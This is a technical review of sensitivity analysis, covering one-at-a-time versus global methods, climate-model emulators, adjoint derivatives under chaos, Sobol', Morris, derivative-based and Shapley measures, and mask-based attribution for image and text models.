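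For each paper, the reviewers recorded whether it analyzed uncertainty, sensitivity or both, whether it did so locally or globally, whether it was about a method or a model, and whether the model was linear. They defined "global" loosely, counting any analysis that varied inputs together, even if the researchers then only looked at scatter plots. Derivatives also counted if the researchers took them at many points rather than one.

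The main finding is that 42% of the highly cited papers failed the basic requirement to explore the space of inputs. This figure leaves out papers with no clear sensitivity analysis and seems to include some papers more than once. In an earlier version of the review, Saltelli and colleagues give the split as 42% one-at-a-time and 58% global. This matches the totals in their table of subjects (215 and 297), which lists a paper under every subject it belongs to. The published version also gives shares of all reviewed papers: 34% one-at-a-time, 41% global, and 25% unclear or without a sensitivity analysis. By those numbers, 45% of the papers with a clear method failed, so any double counting makes little difference.

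A paper that fails this requirement isn't necessarily wrong, because varying one factor at a time is adequate for a linear model. Of the 280 papers reviewed, 57 (20%) used this method, for sensitivity or uncertainty analysis, on a clearly nonlinear model. In another 125, either the method or the model's linearity was unclear. The share of flawed papers is 65% if all of these are counted as flawed, and 37% if they are excluded from the total. Even for the 57, the reviewers judged only the method and did not redo the analysis to see whether the conclusions would change. The review's title calls many published analyses "false", but "unsupported" would fit the evidence better.

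Global analyses outnumbered one-at-a-time analyses in engineering (38 to 16) and environmental science (31 to 22), but not in earth science (11 to 13), which includes much climate modeling.

Modelers have some understandable reasons to keep changing one input at a time. The result is easy to interpret, because any change in the output must come from the input that changed. Changing many inputs at once is also more likely to crash the model, though Saltelli and colleagues count this as an advantage because it exposes bugs. A less respectable reason is that a full analysis may give an embarrassingly wide range of outcomes. The client for a cost-benefit study may not want to learn that the project could produce either large gains or large losses.

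Saltelli and colleagues cite guidelines from the European Commission, the US Office of Management and Budget and the US Environmental Protection Agency that prescribe sensitivity analysis for assessing the impact of policies. The Commission also recommends a seven-point checklist for "sensitivity auditing", which includes checking whether anyone has inflated or shrunk the uncertainty of the inputs to get a desired result. But a requirement to do sensitivity analysis doesn't by itself rule out varying one input at a time. Saltelli and colleagues go further and recommend exploring the inputs globally and analyzing one specific question instead of the model in general.

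### A climate case: the particles that form clouds

Cloud droplets form on tiny airborne particles, or aerosols. The particles that can start a droplet are called cloud condensation nuclei, and their number affects how much sunlight clouds reflect. In *Emulation of a complex global aerosol model to quantify sensitivity*, Lee, Carslaw and colleagues (2011) studied eight uncertain parameters of a model that predicts this number around the world. Members of the group had previously tested similar parameters one at a time.

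One run of the model took about four and a half hours on 32 processor cores. A standard variance analysis needs many thousands of runs, and at that speed 10,000 runs would take five years. Lee and colleagues therefore used an emulator, a fast statistical model that predicts what the slow model would produce. They built and used it in four steps:

1. **Choose the settings.** They picked 80 combinations of the eight parameters, ten per parameter, with a Latin hypercube. This design divides each parameter's range into 80 slices and uses every slice exactly once. Among such designs, they chose one that keeps the points far apart.
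2. **Fit the emulator.** They ran the slow model at these settings and fitted a Gaussian process to the results. A Gaussian process assumes that similar settings give similar outputs. Its predictions match the known runs exactly, and for any other setting it gives a best estimate and a margin of error, which grows with the distance from the known runs.
3. **Test it.** They ran the slow model at 24 new settings, 8 close to the original ones and 16 further away, and checked whether the results fell within the emulator's 95% margins.
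4. **Divide the variance.** They used the emulator in place of the slow model to work out how much of the output's variance came from each parameter and from interactions.

The emulator did well in the tests, except that for London it badly missed the run in which all eight parameters had their lowest values. The slow model predicted many particles in that run, although low sulfur emissions should reduce their number. Eight more runs near that corner of the parameter space confirmed the behavior. Lee and colleagues traced this behavior to rain removing so many existing particles that new ones form rapidly throughout the atmosphere, which they judged physically unrealistic. One-at-a-time tests could not have found this flaw, because it appears only when several parameters are low together. The flaw had little effect on the final results because the corner is a very small part of the space.

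The table gives the percentage of variance due to four of the parameters at ground level in June 2000. "Alone" is the share due to the parameter by itself, and "total" adds all its interactions with other parameters.

| Parameter | London, alone | London, total | Pacific, alone | Pacific, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfur emissions | 79.1 | 82.1 | 0.4 | 6.0 |
| Size at which particles form droplets | 8.2 | 9.5 | 70.2 | 87.2 |
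| Size at which rain removes particles | 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 12.3 |
| Sea spray | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 11.2 |

In London the parameters act almost independently. Their separate effects account for 95% of the variance, and sulfur emissions dominate. At the Pacific site, interactions account for 20% at ground level and about 40% above four kilometers. The size at which rain removes particles has little effect there by itself, but it has a noticeable effect when the size at which particles form droplets is between 0.06 and 0.1 micrometers. A modeler who looked only at separate effects might drop this parameter as unimportant.

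Lee and colleagues treat the "alone" figures as what one-at-a-time tests would find, but this is only roughly right. Those figures average over all values of the other parameters, while a one-at-a-time test fixes them at a single point. Depending on that point, the test could make the rain parameter look either more or less important than 1.8%.

In *Large contribution of natural aerosols to uncertainty in indirect forcing*, the same group (Carslaw, Lee and colleagues) then used the method to study why estimates of how much aerosols have cooled the climate by changing clouds since 1750 are so uncertain. They varied 28 parameters over ranges chosen by experts and ran the model for 168 combinations, once with the emissions of 1750 and once with those of 2000. They estimated the effect at −1.16 watts per square meter, with a 95% range from −0.7 to −1.6. Uncertainty about natural emissions, such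 as sulfur from volcanoes and marine life, caused 45% of the variance, and uncertainty about human emissions caused 34%.

This is surprising, because almost all the natural emissions were the same in both years of each pair of runs, so in a linear model they would cancel out of the difference. They matter because clouds are much more sensitive to extra particles in clean air than in dirty air. As a simplification, suppose cloud brightness rises with the logarithm of the number of particles, which went from 50 to 750 per cubic centimeter. The change in brightness is then $\ln(750/50) = 2.71$. Adding 15 particles in both years reduces it to $\ln(765/65) = 2.47$, and removing 15 raises it to 3.04. But raising both numbers by 30% leaves it at 2.71. A constant source of particles, such as a volcano, therefore creates more uncertainty than a process that scales the particles in both years by the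 same factor.

Interactions generally accounted for less than 10% of the variance, so one-at-a-time tests might have produced much the same ranking. But the group could measure the interactions only by varying the parameters together, and the Pacific results show they had good reason to check.

A variance share also depends on the range the modeler allows. Lee and colleagues let sulfur emissions vary by 30% either way. If better inventories cut this to 15%, the variance due to emissions in London would fall to about a quarter of its original value, because the response is nearly linear. Ignoring interactions, the share would drop from 79% to 49% with no change in the model. Similarly, Carslaw and colleagues think they underestimated the natural share because they gave human sulfur emissions a wider range than recent inventories suggest.

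Emulators need an output that changes smoothly with the inputs, because otherwise the known runs contain little information about the settings between them. They also need more runs as the number of parameters grows. But the approach has spread well beyond these two studies. Regayre, Johnson and colleagues used emulators to explore 27 aerosol and atmospheric parameters in a climate model. In engineering, *Surrogate Modeling for Uncertainty Assessment with Application to Aviation Environmental System Models* presents a similar stand-in for the models of aviation's environmental effects that officials use to make policy. Those models also have many uncertain inputs, and they take too long to compute for the thousands of runs that direct sampling needs.

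### Why derivatives fail in a chaotic climate

A climate modeler usually wants to know how a long-run average, such as mean temperature, responds to a change in a parameter. The adjoint method, the counterpart of a backward pass through a neural network, is an efficient way to compute derivatives. Lea, Allen and Haine (2000), in *Sensitivity analysis of the climate of a chaotic system*, showed that this method can fail badly for long-run averages.

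They used three equations that Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a simplified model of a fluid between a warm plate and a cooler one:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \sigma(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = rx - y - xz, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - bz.$$

Here $r$ is proportional to the temperature difference between the plates, and $z$ is related to the flow of heat. The system is chaotic for the values of $r$ that interested them, so two runs that start almost identically end up following completely different paths. The long-run average of $z$, however, rises almost linearly with $r$, with a slope of about 0.96.

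Lea and colleagues compared this slope with derivatives from runs of different lengths. Very short runs gave derivatives that were too small, because a change in $r$ takes time to affect $z$. Runs of about one cycle gave roughly the right answer on average, but with errors of around 100%. Runs of about 100 cycles, which correspond to a proper climate simulation, gave derivatives of the order of $10^{100}$.

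The average settles down as the run gets longer, so it may seem odd that its derivative explodes. A made-up function shows how both can happen:

$$h(r) = 0.96\,r + \varepsilon \sin(r/\varepsilon^2), \qquad h'(r) = 0.96 + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\cos(r/\varepsilon^2).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the curve stays within 0.01 of a straight line, but its derivative swings between about −99 and 101. Making $\varepsilon$ smaller brings the curve closer to the line and makes the derivative swing more widely. In the Lorenz system, the ripples shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the run's length, while the derivative grows exponentially, by a factor of about 2.5 per unit of time for $r$ between 25 and 30.

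Lea and colleagues recovered the right slope by changing $r$ by a finite amount and running the model again. The change has to be large enough to outweigh the ripples but small enough that the underlying curve stays nearly straight. This method still changes one input at a time, so chaos is a reason to avoid infinitesimal changes but not, by itself, a reason to change all the inputs together.

Lea and colleagues also found that they could partly fix the problem by cutting a very long run into pieces of about one cycle and averaging the derivatives. This gave the right slope to within about 10% for much of the range, with no extra computation. But the pieces must be long enough for the system to respond and short enough that the derivatives don't explode. There may be no such length for a real climate, because its oceans respond over years while its weather becomes unpredictable within weeks.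 Lea and colleagues cite an early adjoint study of a global atmospheric model that used ten-day runs and found a warming of 0.12°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide, when models with a responsive ocean gave 1.5 to 4.5°C. They doubted that averaging would be reliable in complex models and suggested using it to pick out parameters for direct tests, much the same role that Nanda proposed for attribution patching.

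The problem also occurs in models with more than three equations. *Sensitivity analysis of the climate of a chaotic ocean circulation model* compares the two methods in a model of wind-driven ocean currents. With weak winds, the model isn't chaotic, and the adjoint derivatives settle to a stable value as the run gets longer. With stronger winds they diverge, while changing the wind directly works in both cases. McLay (2006) found a similar contrast between ocean models with and without eddies, the swirling currents that make the ocean chaotic. Without eddies, the adjoint results agreed well with direct tests over 690 days. With eddies, the derivatives for currents grew exponentially, although some derivatives for properties such as heat still partly agreed with the direct tests.

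### Where derivatives are still the standard tool

Modelers still use the adjoint method because its computing time hardly depends on the number of inputs. At ten runs per parameter, an emulator for a million parameters would need ten million runs of the slow model, while the adjoint needs one forward run and one backward run. Weather forecasters rely on this when they adjust the huge number of values in a model's initial state to fit recent observations, using adjoint derivatives to work out which way to adjust each value. Chaos limits how long a period of observations they can fit at once, but the derivatives are useful within that limit. *What Is an Adjoint Model?* names sensitivity analysis as the main application of adjoints and argues that their results hold over longer periods than many people would expect from a linear approximation.

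Newer, differentiable climate models have revived interest in derivatives. In these models, software computes the derivatives automatically, which avoids the work of writing an adjoint by hand for a large model. Chaos remains a problem because it is a property of the equations.

Tarantola and colleagues examined about 16,500 publications on sensitivity analysis and found that only roughly a fifth used global methods. They searched for the phrase "global sensitivity analysis", so they probably missed studies that varied inputs together without using that label. This may partly explain why their share is so much lower than the one in the 2019 review, which also differed in covering only highly cited papers.

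Razavi and colleagues describe a family of methods that give a global view by averaging derivatives taken at many points across the whole input space. With an adjoint, 100 points require 100 forward and 100 backward runs, whether the model has ten inputs or a million. For the long-run average of a chaotic model, however, the derivative at each point is meaningless, so averaging them would not help.

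## How do variance-based measures work?

Variance-based measures divide the variance of a model's output into shares, one for each input acting alone and one for each combination of inputs. A made-up model with three inputs shows how this can reveal inputs that a gradient misses:

$$Y = X_1 + 5X_2X_3.$$

The inputs are independent, and each is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. The gradient is $(1, 5X_3, 5X_2)$, which equals (1, 0, 0) at the origin, so $X_1$ looks like the only input that matters. But $X_1$ can move the output by at most 1 in either direction, while $X_2$ and $X_3$ together can move it by up to 5.

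### Splitting the output into effects

The Sobol'-Hoeffding decomposition writes the output as a sum of a constant, a function of each input, a function of each pair of inputs, and so on. Each term comes from a conditional average, which is the average output when some inputs stay fixed and the others vary:

1. The constant $f_0$ is the average of $Y$ over all inputs. In the example it is 0.
2. For each input, fix its value, average over the others and subtract the constant: $f_i(x_i) = E[Y \mid X_i = x_i] - f_0$. This gives $f_1 = x_1$. It also gives $f_2 = 0$, because $5x_2X_3$ averages to zero whatever the value of $x_2$, and $f_3 = 0$ for the same reason.
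3. For each pair, fix both values, average over the rest and subtract all the terms found so far. This gives $f_{23} = 5x_2x_3$ and zero for the other two pairs.
4. Continue with triples and larger groups. Here there is nothing left to explain.

Each term averages to zero over any one of its inputs, and Panin (2019), in *Risk of estimators for Sobol' sensitivity indices based on metamodels*, notes that this makes the decomposition unique. If the inputs are independent, the terms are also uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the output:

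$$\text{Var}(Y) = \sum_i V_i + \sum_{i<j} V_{ij} + \dots + V_{1,2,\dots,k}.$$

An input uniform on (−1, 1) has variance 1/3. In the example, $X_1$ therefore contributes 1/3, and the pair of $X_2$ and $X_3$ contributes 25 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 25/9. The total is 28/9, about 3.11.

With $k$ inputs there are $2^k - 1$ terms, or 1,023 for ten inputs. Analysts seldom compute them all and usually compute two numbers for each input instead.

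### Two indices for two purposes

The first-order index is the share that the aerosol table listed as "alone", and the total index is the share it listed as "total", which includes interactions:

$$S_i = \frac{\text{Var}(E[Y \mid X_i])}{\text{Var}(Y)}, \qquad T_i = \frac{E[\text{Var}(Y \mid X_{\sim i})]}{\text{Var}(Y)}.$$

Here $X_{\sim i}$ stands for all the inputs except $X_i$. Each possible setting of $X_{\sim i}$ gives a curve that shows how $Y$ changes with $X_i$. Dividing the variance of the average curve by $\text{Var}(Y)$ gives the first-order index, and dividing the average of the individual curves' variances by $\text{Var}(Y)$ gives the total index.

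For $X_2$, the curves are straight lines with slope $5X_3$. Half of them go up and half go down, so the average is flat and the first-order index is zero. But nearly every individual line has some variance, and these variances average 25/9.

| Input | Gradient at the origin | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| $X_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0.893 |
| $X_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0.893 |

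The first-order index misses $X_2$ and $X_3$ just as the gradient does, even though it covers the whole range of inputs. In *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025) warn engineers about the same cancellation in partial dependence plots, which show only the average curve. They suggest averaging the standard deviations of the individual curves, which is very close to what the total index does.

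As Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021) explain in *sensobol*, analysts use first-order indices to rank inputs and total indices to decide which ones to discard. The first-order index $S_i$ is the fraction by which the output variance would fall, on average, if the analyst learned the true value of $X_i$, so it helps in deciding which input to measure more precisely. If an input's total index is zero, the analyst can fix that input at any value without changing the output. A first-order index of zero doesn't justify this, since the input may still affect the output through interactions with other inputs.

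Learning an input's value can still be useful when its first-order index is zero. Learning that $X_2 = 0$ would cut the variance from 3.11 to 0.33, and learning that $X_2 = 1$ would raise it to 8.67. These changes average to zero over all possible values. Learning both $X_2$ and $X_3$ would remove 89% of the variance, so a ranking by first-order indices is a poor guide for someone who can measure two inputs.

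The first-order indices add up to only 0.107 because they leave out the interaction. The total indices add up to 1.893 because they include it twice, once for each input involved. When the first-order indices add up to 1, the model has no interactions and each input's total index equals its first-order index.

Large interactions also occur in models that people use in practice. Puy and colleagues analyzed a standard ecological model in which a population grows from a starting size toward a limit. They varied the growth rate, the limit and the starting size, and looked at the population after about 20 steps.

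| Input | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate | 0.03 | 0.76 |
| Limit | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Starting size | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The growth rate has the lowest first-order index, but its interaction with the starting size accounts for 67% of the variance. When the growth rate is above about 2, the population in this model overshoots the limit and then alternates between a high and a low value. The starting size probably matters so much because it affects which of the two values the population has when the run ends.

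### The range is part of the answer

The aerosol example showed that an input's share of the variance depends on how wide its range is. The share also depends on where the range lies. Suppose that $X_2$ and $X_3$ in the made-up model run from 0 to 2 instead of from −1 to 1. The formula and the widths of the ranges stay the same, but the average of $X_3$ rises from 0 to 1, so the average curve for $X_2$ has a slope of 5 instead of 0.

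| Input | First-order, range −1 to 1 | First-order, range 0 to 2 | Total, range −1 to 1 | Total, range 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 0.107 | 0.017 | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| $X_2$ | 0 | 0.421 | 0.893 | 0.562 |
| $X_3$ | 0 | 0.421 | 0.893 | 0.562 |

Most of the interaction has become separate effects of $X_2$ and $X_3$. So whether interactions dominate depends on the input distribution as well as the model. The total index is more robust in this example because it ranks $X_2$ and $X_3$ far above $X_1$ in both cases.

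Puy and colleagues say that modelers often choose a uniform distribution when they know too little to prefer any value within a range. This is a convention, and they still have to pick the ends of the range.

### Estimating the indices by resampling one input

Each index contains a variance inside an average or an average inside a variance, and computing this directly would take a large number of model runs. Analysts avoid this by comparing pairs of runs that differ in a controlled way:

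1. Draw two tables of random input values, $A$ and $B$, each with $N$ rows and one column per input.
2. For each input $i$, make a copy of $A$ in which column $i$ comes from $B$. This copy is $A_B^{(i)}$.
3. Run the model on every row of every table.
4. Compare the outputs row by row.

Each row of $A$ differs from the same row of $A_B^{(i)}$ only in input $i$. Jansen's formula uses these differences to estimate the total index:

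$$T_i \approx \frac{1}{2N\,\text{Var}(Y)}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[f(A)_j - f(A_B^{(i)})_j\right]^2.$$

Suppose a row of $A$ is (0.5, 0.8, 0.5) and the new value of $X_2$ is −0.4. The output changes from 2.5 to −0.5, a difference of 3, and half the square of that difference is 4.5. Over many rows, the halved squares average 25/9, which is the variance due to $X_2$ and its interactions. The formula halves the squares because the squared difference between two independent draws of a quantity averages twice its variance.

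The first-order index comes from comparing the outputs for $B$ and $A_B^{(i)}$, whose corresponding rows share only input $i$. If those outputs tend to be high together and low together, input $i$ must be the reason, so their covariance estimates $\text{Var}(E[Y \mid X_i])$.

The procedure takes $N$ runs for $A$, $N$ for $B$ and $N$ for each of the $k$ copies, or $N(k+2)$ in all. With $N = 100$, the three inputs here take 500 runs, and 1,000 inputs would take 100,200.

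The results are estimates, and their errors can be large. The standard errors below are for 500 runs of the made-up model, with plain random sampling and the output's variance treated as known.

| Index | True value | Standard error with 500 runs |
|---|---|---|
| First-order, $X_1$ | 0.107 | 0.05 |
| First-order, $X_2$ | 0 | 0.16 |
| Total, $X_1$ | 0.107 | 0.01 |
| Total, $X_2$ | 0.893 | 0.16 |

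Sampling error could easily make the estimated first-order index of $X_2$ higher than that of $X_1$, although the true index of $X_2$ is zero. Estimates of a minor input's total index are much more precise, which helps when deciding which inputs to discard. Halving the errors takes four times as many runs. Quasi-random numbers, which fill the input space more evenly than random ones, usually reduce the errors faster.

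Puy and colleagues tried the procedure on a test function with eight inputs and known indices, using 10,240 runs. For the most important input, they estimated a first-order index of 0.72, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.58 to 0.85, and a total index of 0.80, with an interval from 0.73 to 0.87. These estimates are close to the exact values of 0.72 and 0.79, but the intervals overlap too much to show that this input interacts with any other.

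They also computed indices for a dummy input that can't affect the output, to see how large an index estimation error alone could produce. By this standard, they could not distinguish the third input from the dummy, since its estimated total index was only 0.035. But its exact total index is 0.034, and its confidence interval, 0.030 to 0.039, is well above zero. Jansen's formula always gives a dummy an index of exactly zero, because replacing its value never changes the output. The dummy's index must therefore come from a different formula, and it seems too strict a threshold here.

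The choice of formula can matter a lot. *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (Puy, Becker and colleagues, 2020) compared eight formulas for the total index on thousands of randomly built functions with 3 to 100 inputs. Jansen's was among the best, with a median correlation of about 0.9 between the estimated and true rankings. Four of the others had medians of about 0.35 or less. In some cases these four gave many indices below 0 or above 1, which is impossible for the true values, and even reversed the true ranking. Jansen's formula can't go below 0 because it adds up squares.

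The comparison may favor Jansen's formula slightly, since Puy and colleagues also used it, with a much larger sample, to compute the "true" indices. Even so, the formula ranked the inputs well with only 2 to 20 runs per input and almost perfectly from about 40 to 60, which is encouraging for models with many inputs. For slower models, analysts can run the procedure on an emulator like the one Lee and colleagues built for aerosols.

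### Morris screening

Morris's method aims only to separate important inputs from unimportant ones. From each random starting point, it changes one input at a time by a large step $\Delta$, often a third or more of the input's range, and divides the change in output by the step. The result is called an elementary effect:

$$EE_i = \frac{f(x_1, \dots, x_i + \Delta, \dots, x_k) - f(x)}{\Delta}.$$

With $R$ starting points, this takes $R(k+1)$ runs. The method then summarizes each input's elementary effects by their mean $\mu$, their standard deviation $\sigma$, and the mean of their absolute values $\mu^*$, which Campolongo and colleagues added later.

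In the made-up model, the elementary effect of $X_1$ is always 1, so $\mu = \mu^* = 1$ and $\sigma = 0$. The elementary effect of $X_2$ is $5X_3$, which depends on the starting point. Its mean $\mu$ is 0, but $\mu^*$ is 2.5 and $\sigma$ is about 2.9. An analyst who looked only at $\mu$ would mistakenly discard $X_2$, but could avoid this by also checking either $\mu^*$ or $\sigma$.

A large $\sigma$ means that an input's effect varies across the input space, either because the input interacts with others or because its own effect is nonlinear. $\sigma$ doesn't show which. *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* adds that the method can miss features of the model that are much narrower than the step. It also notes that $\mu^*$ often ranks inputs much as the total index does, but that Campolongo and colleagues did not prove a connection.

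### A bound from squared gradients

A proof becomes possible if derivatives replace the large steps. Derivative-based global sensitivity measures average the squared derivative over the whole input distribution:

$$\nu_i = E\left[\left(\frac{\partial Y}{\partial X_i}\right)^2\right].$$

Squaring prevents positive and negative slopes from canceling. For $X_1$ the derivative is always 1, so $\nu_1 = 1$. For $X_2$ it is $5X_3$, so $\nu_2$ is 25/3, or about 8.3.

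Sobol' and Kucherenko proved that $\nu_i$ limits how large the total index can be:

$$T_i \le \frac{C_i\,\nu_i}{\text{Var}(Y)}.$$

The constant $C_i$ depends only on the distribution of $X_i$. It is $(b-a)^2/\pi^2$ for a uniform distribution from $a$ to $b$, and the variance for a normal distribution. The proof has three steps:

1. Separate the output into the terms of the decomposition that involve $X_i$ and those that don't. Only the terms with $X_i$ affect the derivative, and only they count toward the total index.
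2. Hold the other inputs fixed. As a function of $X_i$ alone, the sum of these terms averages to zero. The Poincaré inequality states that the variance of such a function is at most $C_i$ times its average squared slope. Put simply, a function that is never steep can't spread far over a limited range.
3. Average over the other inputs and divide by the variance of $Y$.

In the made-up model, each input has a range of length 2, so $C_i = 4/\pi^2$, or 0.405.

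| Input | $\nu_i$ | Bound on the total index | True total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 0.130 | 0.107 |
| $X_2$ | 8.33 | 1.09 | 0.893 |
| $X_3$ | 8.33 | 1.09 | 0.893 |

The bounds are 22% too high, as they always are when the output is linear in a uniform input. The bound for $X_1$ guarantees that $X_1$ and all its interactions account for at most 13% of the variance. The bound for $X_2$ gives no information, because no total index can exceed 1. *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* also gives a bound that puts less weight on slopes near the ends of the range. In this example, that bound equals the true total index for every input.

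The total index also has lower bounds, which Kucherenko and Song (2016) derive in *Derivative-based Global Sensitivity Measures and Their Link with Sobol' Sensitivity Indices*. For $X_1$ these bounds give about 0.05, so its total index must lie between 0.05 and 0.13. For $X_2$ both lower bounds are zero, because positive and negative slopes cancel again. The derivative measures therefore can't prove that $X_2$ matters, but they correctly give an analyst no grounds for discarding it.

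The main advantage is again that a backward pass takes little computation, at most about six times as much as a run of the model. With 100 sampled points and 1,000 inputs, the bounds would take about as much computation as 600 runs, compared with 100,200 for the resampling method. Without a backward pass, the modeler has to change each input separately to get its derivative, and most of the advantage disappears.

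The bound gets much looser when the output has narrow ripples or sharp edges. It is about 6,600 for the almost straight line with fast ripples that illustrated the problem with chaotic models, with $r$ between 0 and 1. A small sample can also miss a sharp edge entirely. Suppose a model has a single input, uniform on (−1, 1), and its output is 0 on the left half and 1 on the right half, with a ramp of width 0.01 between them. The true total index is 1 and the bound is 81. But on average only one random point in 200 falls on the ramp, so a sample of 100 points has a 61% chance of missing it. The estimated bound would then be 0, and the analyst would discard the model's only input. This can happen because the theorem holds for the exact average over all inputs, not for an estimate from a small sample.

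Rankings by $\nu_i$ are also unreliable for strongly nonlinear models. In the eight-input test function, the ranking is correct because the bound is 4.9 times too high for every input, but it can be wrong when some inputs have more abrupt effects than others.

A small neural network provides some evidence of this. *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods and a Comparative Case Study* (Sadeghi and Matwin, 2024) trained a classifier of handwritten digits to 99% accuracy, used several methods to rank the 784 pixels of each image, and classified the images using only the selected pixels. Morris's $\mu^*$ and $\sigma$ and the total index did best, while $\nu$ gave quite inconsistent results. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the sample size was tuned separately for each method.

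For inputs that are neither uniform nor normal, it is difficult to find a good constant. Lamboni and colleagues extended the bound to many other continuous distributions, but some of their constants were larger than necessary. In *Poincaré inequalities on intervals*, Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2016) showed how to compute the best possible constant for distributions on a limited range.

### When the inputs depend on each other

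Variance shares are guaranteed to sum to 1 only if the inputs are independent. Suppose $Y = X_1 + X_2$, where both inputs are normal with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Each input has a first-order index of 0.9 and a total index of 0.1. The total index is smaller than the first-order index, which is impossible for independent inputs. Either input alone predicts most of the output, so learning the other adds little.

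Cho and Joseph (2026) point out in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* that when two inputs have a correlation of 1, both total indices fall to zero. Discarding one input would then be harmless, but discarding both would leave nothing of the model.

Resampling can also fail when inputs depend on each other. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, give the example of two inputs that can only take the values (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). When the first input is 1, the second has to be 0, so there is no other value to replace it with. Jansen's method would still run the model on (1, 1), a combination that never occurs.

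They recommend Shapley effects instead. In economics, the Shapley value divides a team's earnings among its members. Here the inputs are the team, and the value of a group $u$ of inputs is the variance it explains, $\text{Var}(E[Y \mid X_u])$. If the inputs join an empty group one at a time, the explained variance rises by some amount when input $i$ joins. The Shapley effect of $i$ is the average of that rise over all possible orders, divided by the output's variance.

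In the made-up model, $X_1$ adds 0.107 whenever it joins. $X_2$ adds nothing if it joins before $X_3$ and 0.893 if it joins after. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so the Shapley effects are 0.107, 0.446 and 0.446, and they add up to 1. Owen proved in 2014 that with independent inputs, the Shapley effect splits an interaction equally among the inputs involved. An input's Shapley effect therefore lies between its first-order and total indices.

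With dependent inputs, Shapley effects still add up to 1 and are never negative. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, each input gets 0.5. The amount of computation is a serious obstacle, because the definition involves every possible group of inputs, and 20 inputs form more than a million groups. Song and colleagues developed a way to estimate the effects by random sampling, and *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss, 2017) used an emulator to reduce the number of model runs.

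Shapley effects can also give credit to an input that the model doesn't use. If $Y = X_1$ and $X_2$ has a correlation of 0.9 with $X_1$, then $X_2$ gets a Shapley effect of 0.9²/2, or about 0.4. Owen and Prieur accept this kind of result. They argue that if two inputs determine each other exactly, the output is a function of either one, so equal credit is reasonable. Cho and Joseph call it a serious problem.

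The disagreement is partly about what importance means. Crediting $X_2$ makes sense if the goal is to predict $Y$, because $X_2$ carries information about it, but it is wrong if the goal is to learn what the model computes.

Proportional marginal effects, which Herin and colleagues proposed in 2024, address this by weighting some orders more than others. Cho and Joseph compare the two methods on $Y = X_1 + X_2 + 0.001X_3$, where $X_3$ has a 0.9 correlation with $X_1$. The Shapley effect of $X_3$ is 0.20, and its proportional marginal effect is 0.0000005. Computing these effects exactly also involves every group of inputs, so Cho and Joseph first screen out inputs that appear inactive.

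Another approach is to report separate indices with and without the effect of correlation, as Bénesse, Gamboa and colleagues (2021) do in *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis*. An unused input then gets a positive index when correlations count and zero when they don't. This requires four indices per input, but it avoids choosing a single definition of importance.

### Measures that look beyond variance

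Using variance to measure importance is also a choice, and it gives a lot of weight to rare extremes. Suppose one input adds an amount uniformly distributed between −1 and 1 to the output, and another adds 100 in one run out of every 1,000. The second input accounts for 97% of the variance, although it has no effect in 99.9% of runs. That may be the right answer for an engineer who worries about floods, but not for someone who wants to know what drives a typical result. The rare event is also hard to sample, since 1,000 random runs have a 37% chance of missing it.

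Some measures compare whole distributions instead. The delta index, which Sadeghi and Matwin describe, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the probability density of the output shifts when one input is fixed, averaged over the values of that input. The Cramér-von Mises index, which Bénesse and colleagues use, measures how well an input predicts whether the output falls below a threshold, averaged over many thresholds. Both indices are positive for $X_2$ in the made-up model, because fixing it at 0 narrows the output's range from −6 to 6 down to −1 to 1, even though the average output stays the same.

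## Can variance-based measures show which parts of a prompt matter?

Variance-based measures can rank the words of a prompt and find groups of words that matter only together. Researchers hide random parts of one prompt many times, run the model on each version, and divide the variance of its output among the words and groups of words. This now works for prompts of about a thousand words. But the one direct comparison with gradients on language models used two older text classifiers, and removing one word at a time did best in that comparison.

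A variance share requires inputs that vary over a known range, and a word has no obvious range. Masking avoids this problem by giving each word a variable that equals 1 if the model sees the word and 0 if the mask hides it. A random mask sets all these variables at once. The resulting index is global over masks, because any combination of words may be missing, but local to the prompt, because it doesn't apply to other prompts. Masking also makes the inputs independent, as variance shares require, even though the words in real text depend on each other.

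### Masking regions of an image

The method began with image classifiers, in Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*. It has three steps:

1. Divide the image into an 11 × 11 grid. A mask gives each of the 121 regions a number between 0 and 1, where 1 leaves the region as it is, 0 replaces it with a plain color, and values in between mix the two.
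2. Apply the resampling procedure from the previous section to two tables of 32 quasi-random masks. This takes 32 × (121 + 2) = 3,936 runs of the classifier.
3. Stretch the resulting grid of total indices to the size of the image.

A total index is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a region supports the prediction or counts against it. A signed version hides each region once by itself and takes the sign from whether the score rises or falls.

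Fel and colleagues used two main tests. The pointing game measures how often the highest-scored pixel lies inside a box that people drew around the object. In the deletion test, applied here to pixels, a lower score is better. The competing methods include Grad-CAM, which combines gradients with the activations of a late layer, and RISE, which averages thousands of random masks, weighting each by the score it produces.

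| Method | Pointing game, VGG16 | Pointing game, ResNet50 | Deletion, VGG16 | Deletion, ResNet50V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 76.3% | 72.3% | 0.134 | 0.174 |
| Integrated gradients | – | – | 0.095 | 0.123 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6% | 90.4% | 0.118 | 0.141 |
| RISE | 86.9% | 86.4% | 0.121 | 0.127 |
| Total index | 87.7% | 89.6% | 0.109 | 0.121 |
| Signed total index | 89.8% | 86.7% | 0.114 | 0.145 |

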